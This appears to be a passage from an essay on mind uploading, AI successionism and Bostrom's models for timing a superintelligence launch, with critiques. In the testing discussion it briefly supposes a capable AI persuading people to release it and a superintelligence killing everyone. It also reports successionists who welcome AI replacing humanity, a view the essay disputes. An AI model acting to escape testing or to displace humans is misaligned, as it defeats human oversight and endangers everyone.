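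The comparison with ordinary turnover is weaker than it looks, because the body replaces biological material with more biological material. Someone who thinks a person is a living brain has a principled reason to treat silicon differently. Chalmers also assumes that an artificial part can reproduce a neuron's behaviour perfectly, and he accepts that this would be impossible if neurons did something no computer can simulate.

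He still finds it very plausible that Dave survives, and he then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive replacement over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it over several hours, and it is hard to see why minutes or seconds should be different. In the extreme case, a machine replaces the whole brain at once. A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages are what preserve Dave, because each new part joins a brain that is already working.

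Parfit doubted that survival could depend on whether the brain is replaced gradually. He imagined a surgeon who removes a hundredth of a brain and inserts a replica, a hundred times over. In a second procedure, the surgeon removes all the parts before inserting any replicas. The patient ends up with the same brain either way, so it would be strange if one procedure killed him and the other didn't. But by the same reasoning, anyone who is sure that the second procedure is fatal can conclude that the first is fatal too.

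### When the original is still alive

Parfit opens his discussion of identity with a story about a man who travels to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds a replica who remembers pressing the button. After years of such trips, he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. The new scanner has left his body intact but damaged his heart, and he will die within days. He talks to his replica on a screen. The replica promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. This consoles him a little, though when he pinches himself, the replica feels nothing.

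Chalmers uses the same case against uploading. A scanner copies Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and that he keeps Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. So a scan that destroys the brain seems to kill the person and leave a digital twin.

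Some philosophers avoid this by saying that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely continuous with him. On this view, Dave is BioDave if BioDave still exists, and DigiDave if not. Many people want these answers, but the view makes survival depend oddly on outside events. DigiDave could be running on a computer in another city, and whether he was Dave would depend on what had happened to a body he couldn't see. Saying that both are Dave is no better, because BioDave and DigiDave would then have to be the same person, even when one is hungry and the other isn't.

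Chalmers thinks an optimist should treat the case as fission, as if a surgeon had put the two halves of Dave's brain into two bodies. Dave would survive as both without being identical to either, and both could claim his house.

The copy case also makes it harder to defend merging as protection. If a hostile superintelligence is about to kill everyone and a woman makes a copy of herself that can escape, the original woman is in as much danger as before.

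### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in her book *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI could end the self it was supposed to improve. In an extract titled *Mind design*, she imagines a shop in 2045 that sells brain chips such as "Human Calculator" for mathematical ability and "Zen Garden" for deep meditation. She warns that after too many changes the person who remains may not be the customer, and that each person who enhances might die in the process without anyone knowing.

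In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called "Merge" that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether she should buy it depends on what a person is. The table lists the four kinds of theory they discuss, and the closest-continuer view from Chalmers. It assumes for now that the upload is conscious.

| What a person is | Gradual replacement | A scan that destroys the brain | A copy alongside the living original |
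|---|---|---|---|
| A particular brain and body | The person ends, perhaps by degrees | The person dies | The original is the person |
| A continuing psychology | The person survives if her memories and character do | The person survives | Both qualify, so the theory needs an extra rule |
| Whatever continues her most closely | The person survives | The person survives | The original is the person |
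| A soul | Depends on whether the soul stays | Depends on whether the soul moves | Depends on where the soul is |
| Nothing that lasts | Nobody's survival is at stake | Nobody's survival is at stake | Nobody's survival is at stake |

People who want to merge with machines usually think of the mind as software that can move between computers. Turner and Schneider object that a program is a list of instructions and, like an equation, has no place in space or time, whereas people live through time and make things happen. Defenders could answer that a person is the program while it is running, which does have a place and time. But two computers can run the same program at once, so this answer faces the same problem as the case of BioDave and DigiDave.

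Schneider recommends "metaphysical humility". Nobody knows which theory is right, and no experiment seems able to settle the question, since an upload would believe she was the original whether or not she was. Turner and Schneider want regulators to require that customers be told about the dispute before they buy, as patients are told about a drug's risks. For now, they prefer biological enhancements to devices that replace brain tissue.

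This is good advice for a healthy woman of thirty, who might be risking fifty years of life, but a woman with a week to live has much less to lose. Chalmers would hesitate before a destructive scan, but he would happily choose gradual uploading over staying in an increasingly slow biological body. Humility is therefore compatible with some people uploading. It is hard to reconcile with a safety strategy that requires billions of people to merge quickly, because they would all be making the same bet at once, and the rest couldn't learn from survivors' reports whether it had succeeded.

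### Parfit on what matters

Parfit thought personal identity was the wrong thing to worry about. *The Unimportance of Identity* considers operations that replace 30, 50 or 70 percent of someone's cells with exact duplicates. If there were always a fact about whether the patient survived, a few critical cells would have to make the difference. Nobody could ever find out which ones, because the patient would wake up feeling like himself in every case.

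Parfit saw no good evidence for souls, and he thought that without them there was nothing further to discover. Someone who replaces half the components of an audio system already knows everything that happened to it and only has to decide whether to call it the same system. Parfit believed that questions about identity in these cases are similarly empty.

Parfit thought people should care mostly about whether someone in the future will have their memories, intentions and character. Philosophers call this psychological relation Relation R, and Steuwer (2020) notes in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that it counts for Parfit whatever causes it. Parfit therefore didn't need to claim that an upload would be the same person. The condition for identity that Olson (2015) quotes from him requires psychological continuity to have its normal cause, which is enough of the same brain, so an upload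 doesn't meet it. But Parfit thought this mattered little, and that being destroyed and then replicated was about as good as ordinary survival.

One objection in lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare is that causes can matter. A kind remark is worth more if the speaker means it than if she only wants to spare someone's feelings, even when the words are the same. Parfit (1987) was also drawn to the ordinary view, and admitted that he would find it hard to believe that a man with a replica has no reason to be concerned about his own approaching death.

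Transhumanists might welcome Parfit's view, because it removes the worry that an upload is "only a copy". But the psychological connections that Parfit valued in survival come in degrees, and they weaken as a person changes. On her first day, an upload remembers the original woman's life and shares her plans. After a thousand years of enhancement, she may remember almost none of it and want entirely different things. Chalmers thinks that a person can survive changing completely if each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. Even if he is right, Parfit's view implies that the original woman has little reason to care specially about such a distant version of herself.

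### Whether anyone is there

An upload could be conscious without being the original person, just as an identical twin is conscious but is a different person. It could also lack consciousness, and talk about pain and sunsets while feeling and seeing nothing. Parfit thought questions about identity could be empty, but he didn't think this about questions of consciousness. In his view, an insect that wriggles after an injury either feels pain or doesn't, however we describe it.

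Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on organisation, so a computer with the right causal structure would be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He says nobody understands how silicon could produce consciousness, but that the same is true of neurons.

Chalmers supports this by going back to gradual replacement. Dave's consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade slowly or last throughout. If it vanished suddenly, all of it would have to depend on one tiny part. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white, yet still praise the colours of a sunset and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that anyone could be so badly mistaken about his own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would probably last.

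Dave would praise the sunset in all three cases, because the new parts reproduce his behaviour by definition, so nothing he says can be evidence for one case over another. Schneider's proposed "chip test" runs into a similar problem. Doctors would put chips in parts of the brain responsible for consciousness and watch for signs that some of a patient's experience had gone. A report of loss would be informative, but a patient who felt fine might have either a conscious replacement or just a very good imitation of one.

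Chalmers predicts that most people will stop worrying once they have friends and relatives who are partly uploaded and behave normally. He is probably right, but people would be just as reassured if the procedure had removed all conscious experience.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which no being is conscious or has a welfare that matters. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". People usually picture AI creating such a world after wiping out humanity, but humans could also create it by merging with AI one by one, each apparently satisfied with the result, and this would be no better for them than extinction.

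### Those who would accept replacement

Transhumanists want some version of humanity to continue, while successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, even if every human died. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes meeting some successionists at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the event on the theme of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over.

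Faggella told the audience that the capacity for experience may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, with humanity as the torch that carries it for now. He asked why humanity shouldn't let AI carry the flame further if AI could do so and have forms of bliss no human can imagine.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk wouldn't accept that digital minds should take over. The word implies that preferring humans is a prejudice, like racism. According to *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critic's essay in Truthdig, the prominent reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton has argued that succession to AI is inevitable and that people shouldn't resist it, though the machines may "displace us from existence".

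Samuel says that this is no longer a fringe view. Her evidence is that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Their attendance shows interest, but it doesn't show that they agreed. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to say that AI should remain a tool.

Page's charge of speciesism doesn't justify letting AI replace humans. If some AI systems are conscious, it may well be wrong to ignore their suffering just because they aren't human. But people who object to speciesism towards animals usually want humans to stop killing animals, and would be appalled by a plan to exterminate dogs in favour of a happier species. The claim that replacement is inevitable doesn't justify it either, since people generally resist their own deaths even though death is inevitable.

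Faggella's argument is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the successor being conscious, and nobody knows how to check that. It also depends on getting the successor he describes. A reader of the LessWrong post *The memetics of AI successionism* condensed one of its replies into the slogan "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get". Companies racing each other to build powerful AI have no particular reason to produce a blissful one, and once it had taken over, nobody could reverse the takeover.

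People who reject succession want to preserve different things. Some mainly want human values to last. They might be content with a distant future of artificial beings who loved each other, made discoveries and were curious about the world. One AI researcher at the symposium thought even less was enough. He was cheerful about extinction because AI systems learn from human writing, so he thought the human spirit would live on in them. But a system can learn from everything people have written about love without caring about anyone, which is why alignment is a problem.

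Others want living humans to last. Samuel's own reply is that nothing has value from a cosmic viewpoint. Things are valuable to someone, and human lives are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that AI would be better from the universe's viewpoint, but it doesn't settle how to weigh human lives against those of conscious AI systems, whose lives would be valuable to them. Samuel also doesn't want to keep humanity exactly as it is. She thinks Pope Leo's advice to use technology for healing but not augmentation is too static, because humans have always changed themselves. Farming, for example, reshaped their jaws.

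### One project or two

Critics often treat merger and succession as the same project. They point out that both lead to a world where biological humans are gone or no longer in charge, and that their supporters mix. At drinks after the symposium, Samuel sat near a biologist who wanted AI to figure out how to merge with humans and then control both its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select group of people to make the transition, which would mean everyone else was replaced.

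Transhumanist vocabulary encourages the suspicion that merging replaces people. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* defines extropianism as including the belief that people should "create or become" many kinds of posthuman minds. The phrase treats the two as equal alternatives, although becoming such a mind would mean surviving and creating one would mean having a successor. The article also questions whether the TESCREAL label, which Gebru and Torres use for the whole bundle of ideologies, is informative.

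Schneider's warning gives the critics a better argument than shared parties do. If uploading kills the person and leaves a copy, a society that uploads itself has replaced its members with machines. Merging with AI would then differ from being succeeded by it only in what people believed when they consented.

Many transhumanists deny the connection, with good reason. Someone who wants to live for five hundred years can't be indifferent to an AI that would kill her next year. Turner and Schneider note that transhumanists have always insisted that enhancement should be optional, whereas extinction would remove the option of staying human. Musk, the best-known advocate of merging, also took humanity's side in the quarrel over speciesism.

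A successionist can accept the death of everyone now alive if the successor is good enough. A transhumanist who wants existing people to become posthuman has to count those deaths as a failure. She can also let others refuse to merge, provided that they can still earn a living and keep their rights without an implant. If Parfit is right, however, the boundary between preserving people and replacing them is less sharp than either side would like. An upload who has changed beyond recognition over a thousand years may be hardly more psychologically connected to the person who chose to upload than an AI built by someone else would be.

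## Calculations that weigh future lives against people alive today

People who hope that AI will make them posthuman have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying before such AI arrives. Bostrom has analyzed this trade-off twice, 23 years apart. Safety mattered far more than speed when he counted everyone who might ever live, but when he counted only people who already exist, moving fast was often better, even at a high risk of extinction.

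On the impersonal view, creating additional good lives makes an outcome better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose.

### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that stars are pouring out energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, the energy of one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run

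10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once. If each of them lived for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would cost 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom puts this at about 10²⁹ lives per second. (A century has about three billion seconds, so 3 × 10²⁸ is nearer, but a factor of three makes no difference to the argument.)

Readers who doubt that simulated people would count as people can use his estimate for biological humans. With ten billion around each star, there would be 10²³ in all, and the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives per second.

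Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can speed up or delay settlement by decades at most. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, with every year worth the same. A ten-million-year delay would lose a hundredth of the total value, which is as much as would be gained by cutting the risk of never settling by one percentage point. Galaxies may last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom wrote that a one-point reduction was worth a delay of over ten million years.

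According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use that phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, for example because an asteroid kills everyone. Bostrom originally used it for the loss from expanding late, which he argued hardly matters compared with the loss from never expanding.

### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

If value adds up in this way, humanity could lose almost all of its potential value without anyone dying early. Ten billion people living contentedly on Earth would be one part in 10¹³ of the biological population that Bostrom imagined in space.

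His definition of existential risk reflects this. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he rebuilt his older classification around technological maturity, which means having nearly all the feasible productive power and control over nature. One of the new classes is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Like the crunches in his 2002 paper, stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives a full life. If humanity couldn't reach maturity without superintelligence, a permanent ban on it might therefore count as an existential catastrophe too.

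The 2013 paper also gives a smaller estimate that excludes space and simulated minds. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years, it could support at least 10¹⁶ more lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one part in 10⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" that politicians might take this claim literally. On these numbers, a very slight chance of making AI safer would be worth more than the certainty of saving a million people from disease.

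### Thorstad's objection to the arithmetic

Many critics object to the values behind these calculations. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the values for the sake of argument and disputes the mathematics.

Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century, and let *v* be the value of a century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is then

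*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20 percent, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and everything that may follow. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

The risk *r* cancels out. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth one century. Cutting it from 20 to 19 percent makes *f* 0.05, so the gain is worth five years of the world as it is, compared with Bostrom's ten million years. If civilisation expands and each century is worth *v* more than the one before, the gain becomes *fv*/*r*, which is still only 25 years.

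The result is low because saving humanity from one disaster achieves less if another is likely to follow. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of reducing risk often leave out this background danger. The large estimates hold only if that danger is tiny. For humanity to have even a one percent chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk must stay below about one in two million per century.

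Longtermists usually reply that the present is a "time of perils". Humanity has technology that could destroy it and hasn't yet learned to control that technology, but may be safe once it gets through this period. If later centuries each carry a risk of one in ten thousand, cutting today's risk by one percentage point is worth ten thousand years. The later risk has to fall to one in ten million per century for the same cut to be worth Bostrom's ten million years.

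Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such safety are weak. Settling other planets might protect people from asteroids, but it would do little against a hostile superintelligence that could follow them. An aligned superintelligence is more promising, because it might guard against war, engineered diseases and rival AI systems. It might make humanity much safer, but nobody has evidence that it would hold the risk to one in ten million per century for millions of years.

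If Thorstad is right, reducing existential risk doesn't automatically outweigh everything else that money could do. Extinction would still kill eight billion people, which is reason enough to spend heavily on preventing it.

### Counting only people who exist

Bostrom's 2003 paper already briefly discussed the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, he wrote, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person. He called this a disaster comparable in size with world poverty, hunger and disease, so a utilitarian who holds this view should think preventing extinction very important but not overwhelmingly so. However, if people now alive have even a small chance of living for an extremely long time, they have a lot to gain from fast progress. He thought it unjustified to put that chance below one percent.

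Bostrom (2026) turned that discussion into a series of models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only existing people and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Refusing the operation is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive today will die within decades.

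The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let *x* be the probability that a launch kills everyone at once. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case.

Someone whose yearly risk of death stays constant at *m* can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Without a launch, a person can therefore expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. With a launch, she has a chance of 1 − *x* of getting *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching gives her more if

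(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀,

which rearranges to

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀).

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. He supposes that superintelligence could permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Even if life were no better than before, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

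The 97 percent limit comes mainly from assuming that superintelligence would end ageing. If it did little to slow ageing and people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those years were also twice as good as present ones, the limit would be 67 percent. If superintelligence made life neither longer nor better, the limit would be zero.

### How long to wait

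Nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching. Researchers might make the system safer first, although some people would die while they worked. In the next model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls steadily, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Here *r* is the speed of safety progress, no longer Thorstad's risk per century. The wait that gives existing people the most years of life is

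*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent now and falls by 10 percent of its value each year. Then *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years, which would leave a risk of about 19 percent at launch. Waiting another year would cut the risk further, but the expected gain would be smaller than the loss from people dying in the meantime.

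Bostrom makes the model more realistic in stages. He first adds a discount rate of 3 percent a year, for people who care less about what happens to them later. He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Finally, he lets extra years count for less as a life gets longer, because ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would have 1,390. He notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left.

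The table shows some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column from the fourth onwards keeps the assumptions of the column before it and adds one.

| Risk now | Fall in risk per year | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also count for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
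| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Very fast safety progress shortens the wait because researchers soon finish most of the work. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because waiting achieves so little. (One published value is wrong. For a risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the paper's first table of waits has 14.3 years, but its formula gives about 31.)

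Bostrom concludes that the best delays are still usually modest under the added assumptions. This is true when safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent or more each year, but not when progress is slow. In the second row, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to more than four years. Discounting also changes the simple choice between launching now and never launching. At a discount rate of 3 percent, with no improvement in quality, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 percent, because most of the extra 1,360 years are too far away to count for much.

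Discounting doesn't always favour delay. If life after a launch would be much better, impatient people want to reach it sooner.

Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard can even use the model to defend a long halt. With all of these assumptions included, the best wait is 294 years if the risk starts at 95 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year. Everyone alive today would be dead by then, but on those numbers they would do better to live out their ordinary lives. Bostrom and the people who want a halt therefore disagree partly about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast research can make it safer, and nobody has measured either.

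### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress steadily. Before a human-level AI exists, researchers can study only theories and weaker systems. Once they have the actual system, they can test it, change it and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of his scenarios, human-level AI is five years away. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until it is built, then at an annual rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. If the risk starts at 50 percent, developers should pause for 1.3 years after building the system, until the fast progress ends.

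If they can also speed up the first stage, they should build the system immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At the rates he assumes, the launch would come five years earlier and the remaining risk would be about 26 percent instead of 20. Existing people would accept six more percentage points of extinction risk to gain those five years. *Astronomical Waste* implies that reducing the risk by six percentage points would justify a delay of at least sixty million years.

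Safety tests can improve the timing. Bostrom also models developers who don't know how dangerous their system is and who run tests that riskier systems fail more often. In the scenario with AI five years away, they wait 3.2 years on average instead of 1.3, and the average risk at launch falls from 20 to 17 percent. In some other scenarios, good results let them launch sooner. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

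The advice to hurry towards human-level AI depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes without data. It also depends on developers being able to control a dangerous system while they study it. In the models, AI kills everyone only at launch. But a system capable enough to be worth pausing over might persuade people to release it during testing, as Chalmers warned. If building such a system is itself dangerous, reaching human-level AI early is much less attractive.

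A pause may also be hard to get. Bostrom thinks the best kind would have the leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new authority to enforce it. But he says any lead today amounts to a few months, less than the 1.3 years in his example. A pause imposed by governments could last longer, though he worries it might drive the work into secret military programmes, create heavy surveillance, or turn into a permanent ban. He therefore says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

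### Who gains most from haste

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier AI launch, since they have less to lose and many of them have less time. A healthy woman of 25 can wait 20 years for a safer launch, but her grandmother probably won't live that long.

Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. On this view, society should give extra weight to the people who want to hurry, so the best launch date is earlier. According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

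Someone might object that a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, and that society should protect the young from dying early. If so, the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom replies that people undervalue long lives because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in return for excellent health.

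The study is good evidence that very old people value their remaining time, but not that they would risk losing it. A patient who refuses to give up five weeks for perfect health may be even less willing to accept a one-in-five chance that she and her grandchildren die immediately.

### The price of one year

A simpler calculation, which uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day but is not his own, shows how much depends on whom one counts. At that rate, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 62 million people, or 0.8 percent of those now alive.

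Suppose that a successful launch would save everyone then living and that a failed one would kill them all. Let *p* be the risk now and *p*′ the risk in a year. Launching now saves a share 1 − *p* of today's people on average. Waiting saves 0.992 × (1 − *p*′), because 0.8 percent have died in the meantime. The two are equal when

*p* − *p*′ = 0.008 × (1 − *p*′).

To break even, the one-year delay must therefore cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.8 × (1 − risk after waiting) percentage points. If the risk after waiting is 20 percent, the delay must have cut it by 0.64 points. If the risk is 90 percent, a cut of 0.08 points is enough, because an earlier launch would probably not have saved the people who died during the wait.

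If the risk is around 20 percent, reducing it by one percentage point is worth about a year and a half of delay to people now alive. On the impersonal view, it is worth more than ten million years. The second figure is more than six million times the first, mostly because the impersonal view counts people who don't exist yet.

The calculation also shows a weakness in Bostrom's waiting times. He sets the death rate, *m*₀, at 2.5 percent a year because a constant rate of that size gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But most people die late in life, so only 0.8 percent of people now alive will die in the coming year. His model therefore overstates the death rate in the first years of waiting about threefold. Using 0.8 percent in his formula, the wait for a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right answer is somewhere between the two, because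 the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Waiting 15 years is a very different policy from waiting nine, though both waits are far shorter than ten million years.

### Would everyone live longer?

Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out cures for other causes of death and more radical possibilities such as uploading. It is conservative only if one accepts that superintelligence would end ageing and that the treatment would reach everyone. He expects that new medicines from AI slightly weaker than superintelligence would not save many lives quickly, since clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. A superintelligence might remove those obstacles, but he doesn't explain how.

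The rule uses average life expectancy, so it ignores how the extra years are distributed. If a tenth of humanity could expect 1,400 years and everybody else still had 40, the average would be 176 years, and the rule would allow a risk of up to 77 percent. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives with no prospect of a longer life, and would have good reason to oppose the launch. Bostrom accepts that citizens of the leading country and people who take part in a successful launch might gain more than others, but he leaves that question outside the scope of his paper.

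Someone who wants a longer life might get it without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine or a more limited AI greatly slowed ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safe launch. Bostrom agrees, and in a version of his model where deaths fall sharply before the launch and people discount the future only a little, the best pause can exceed 40 years. A transhumanist who accepts his argument therefore has a strong reason to fund research on ageing, which doesn't risk human extinction.

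### What people want besides years of life

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and many want to live in a world they can understand.

Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but love for parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and perhaps by making them more intelligent. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had planned and then put off.

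His reply about families is reasonable, but nothing offsets existing people's wish for humanity to continue. The models can't include that wish because they count only expected years of life. In the simple model, a 50 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a randomly chosen half of humanity. But in the second case, the survivors could rebuild and have children. A childless 80-year-old woman who is fond of the human race could consistently think the chance of extinction much worse.

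Another commenter pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom can answer that no earlier generation had a serious prospect of ending ageing, but that only shows that they never faced the choice. Someone who is glad that earlier generations wouldn't have taken such a gamble has a reason to hesitate now.

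Häggström's complaint is partly about presentation. Bostrom says clearly that he is examining a person-affecting view and leaving the impersonal one for later. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions without having to defend them. Bostrom told Kulveit that he wouldn't call the person-affecting view correct, but that its consequences were worth working out because it might be part of a more plausible moral outlook. He also conceded that people might quote the paper carelessly.

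Philosophers often study one moral view at a time, as Bostrom did with the impersonal view in 2003. Still, he opens the abstract by saying that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, before he mentions any restriction on the analysis. Readers who remember only the comparison will think he has shown more than he has.

### Surgery without consent

A patient normally decides for herself whether to have an operation, but the head of a company might decide whether to launch a superintelligence that would affect everyone. Häggström argued in an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), that such a risk requires informed consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent, and is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

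Kulveit argued similarly that in this version of the surgery a social planner decides and the patient's wishes don't matter. Bostrom answered that a patient needs to know the risks and benefits before she can choose, and that someone can analyse these without claiming the right to choose for her. He added that, in practice, the decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

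This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not of using the result to justify launching without asking people. Häggström suspects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even one percent as absurd. That is a guess, and some people with terminal illnesses would surely answer differently. But if he is even roughly right, the models, which are supposed to count only existing people, don't describe what those people want.

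### No bed nets in the model

Caring only about people alive today can favour developing superintelligence sooner, but the case for accepting a high risk of extinction depends on superintelligence ending ageing. The calculation also leaves out relieving poverty now, because the only choice in all of Bostrom's models is when to build and launch superintelligence. A child who will die of malaria this year is counted in the death rate that superintelligence might later reduce, but the models include no option to buy her a bed net.

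Such a purchase could save her without raising anyone's risk of extinction, so a person-affecting utilitarian would have to compare it with what the same money could do to make AI safer or bring it sooner. Bostrom was more open about this in his 2003 paper. He wrote that if nobody now alive was going to live for an extremely long time, there would be "no easy answer" about whether to work on preventing extinction or on problems such as hunger and disease, and the choice would depend on where a particular person could do the most good.

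## The charge that present suffering is neglected, and the replies

Someone who cares only about people alive today still has to choose between buying bed nets and funding AI safety. Critics of transhumanism and longtermism often treat this choice as easy. But when they say that these movements neglect present suffering, they may have any of several complaints in mind:

- It is wrong to let speculative future beings outweigh people in need.
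- A small group of enthusiasts has defined humanity's worst risks by values that most people don't hold.
- The ideas descend from eugenics, and effective altruism is a respectable cover for them.
- Only the rich would get to merge with AI, and they would own the machines.
- Reducing suffering should come before creating happy posthumans.

These complaints need separate answers because some of them conflict, and a critic can be right about one but wrong about another.

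### People who exist and people who might

One critic, Peter Singer, helped inspire effective altruism with his writing on famine and charity. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) responded to Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who had argued that humanity might begin to populate the galaxy this century. Singer accepted that this "could be true" but worried about how people would act on it. Compared with a future spread across billions of stars, every present problem except extinction can seem trivial, and nearly anything that makes that future more likely can start to look justified. Singer pointed out that Marx never imagined a regime that would terrorise people in his name, but Lenin and Stalin used his vision of where history was going to excuse what they did.

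His practical advice was that people who want to reduce extinction risk should prefer methods that also help people now and in the near future. He thought that helping people out of poverty and into education was as likely as almost anything else to improve humanity's prospects, and worth doing even if the present turned out not to be a decisive moment. In Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?* (2019), he says it is excellent if some people want to give to AI safety, but he doesn't think the work merits large-scale investment.

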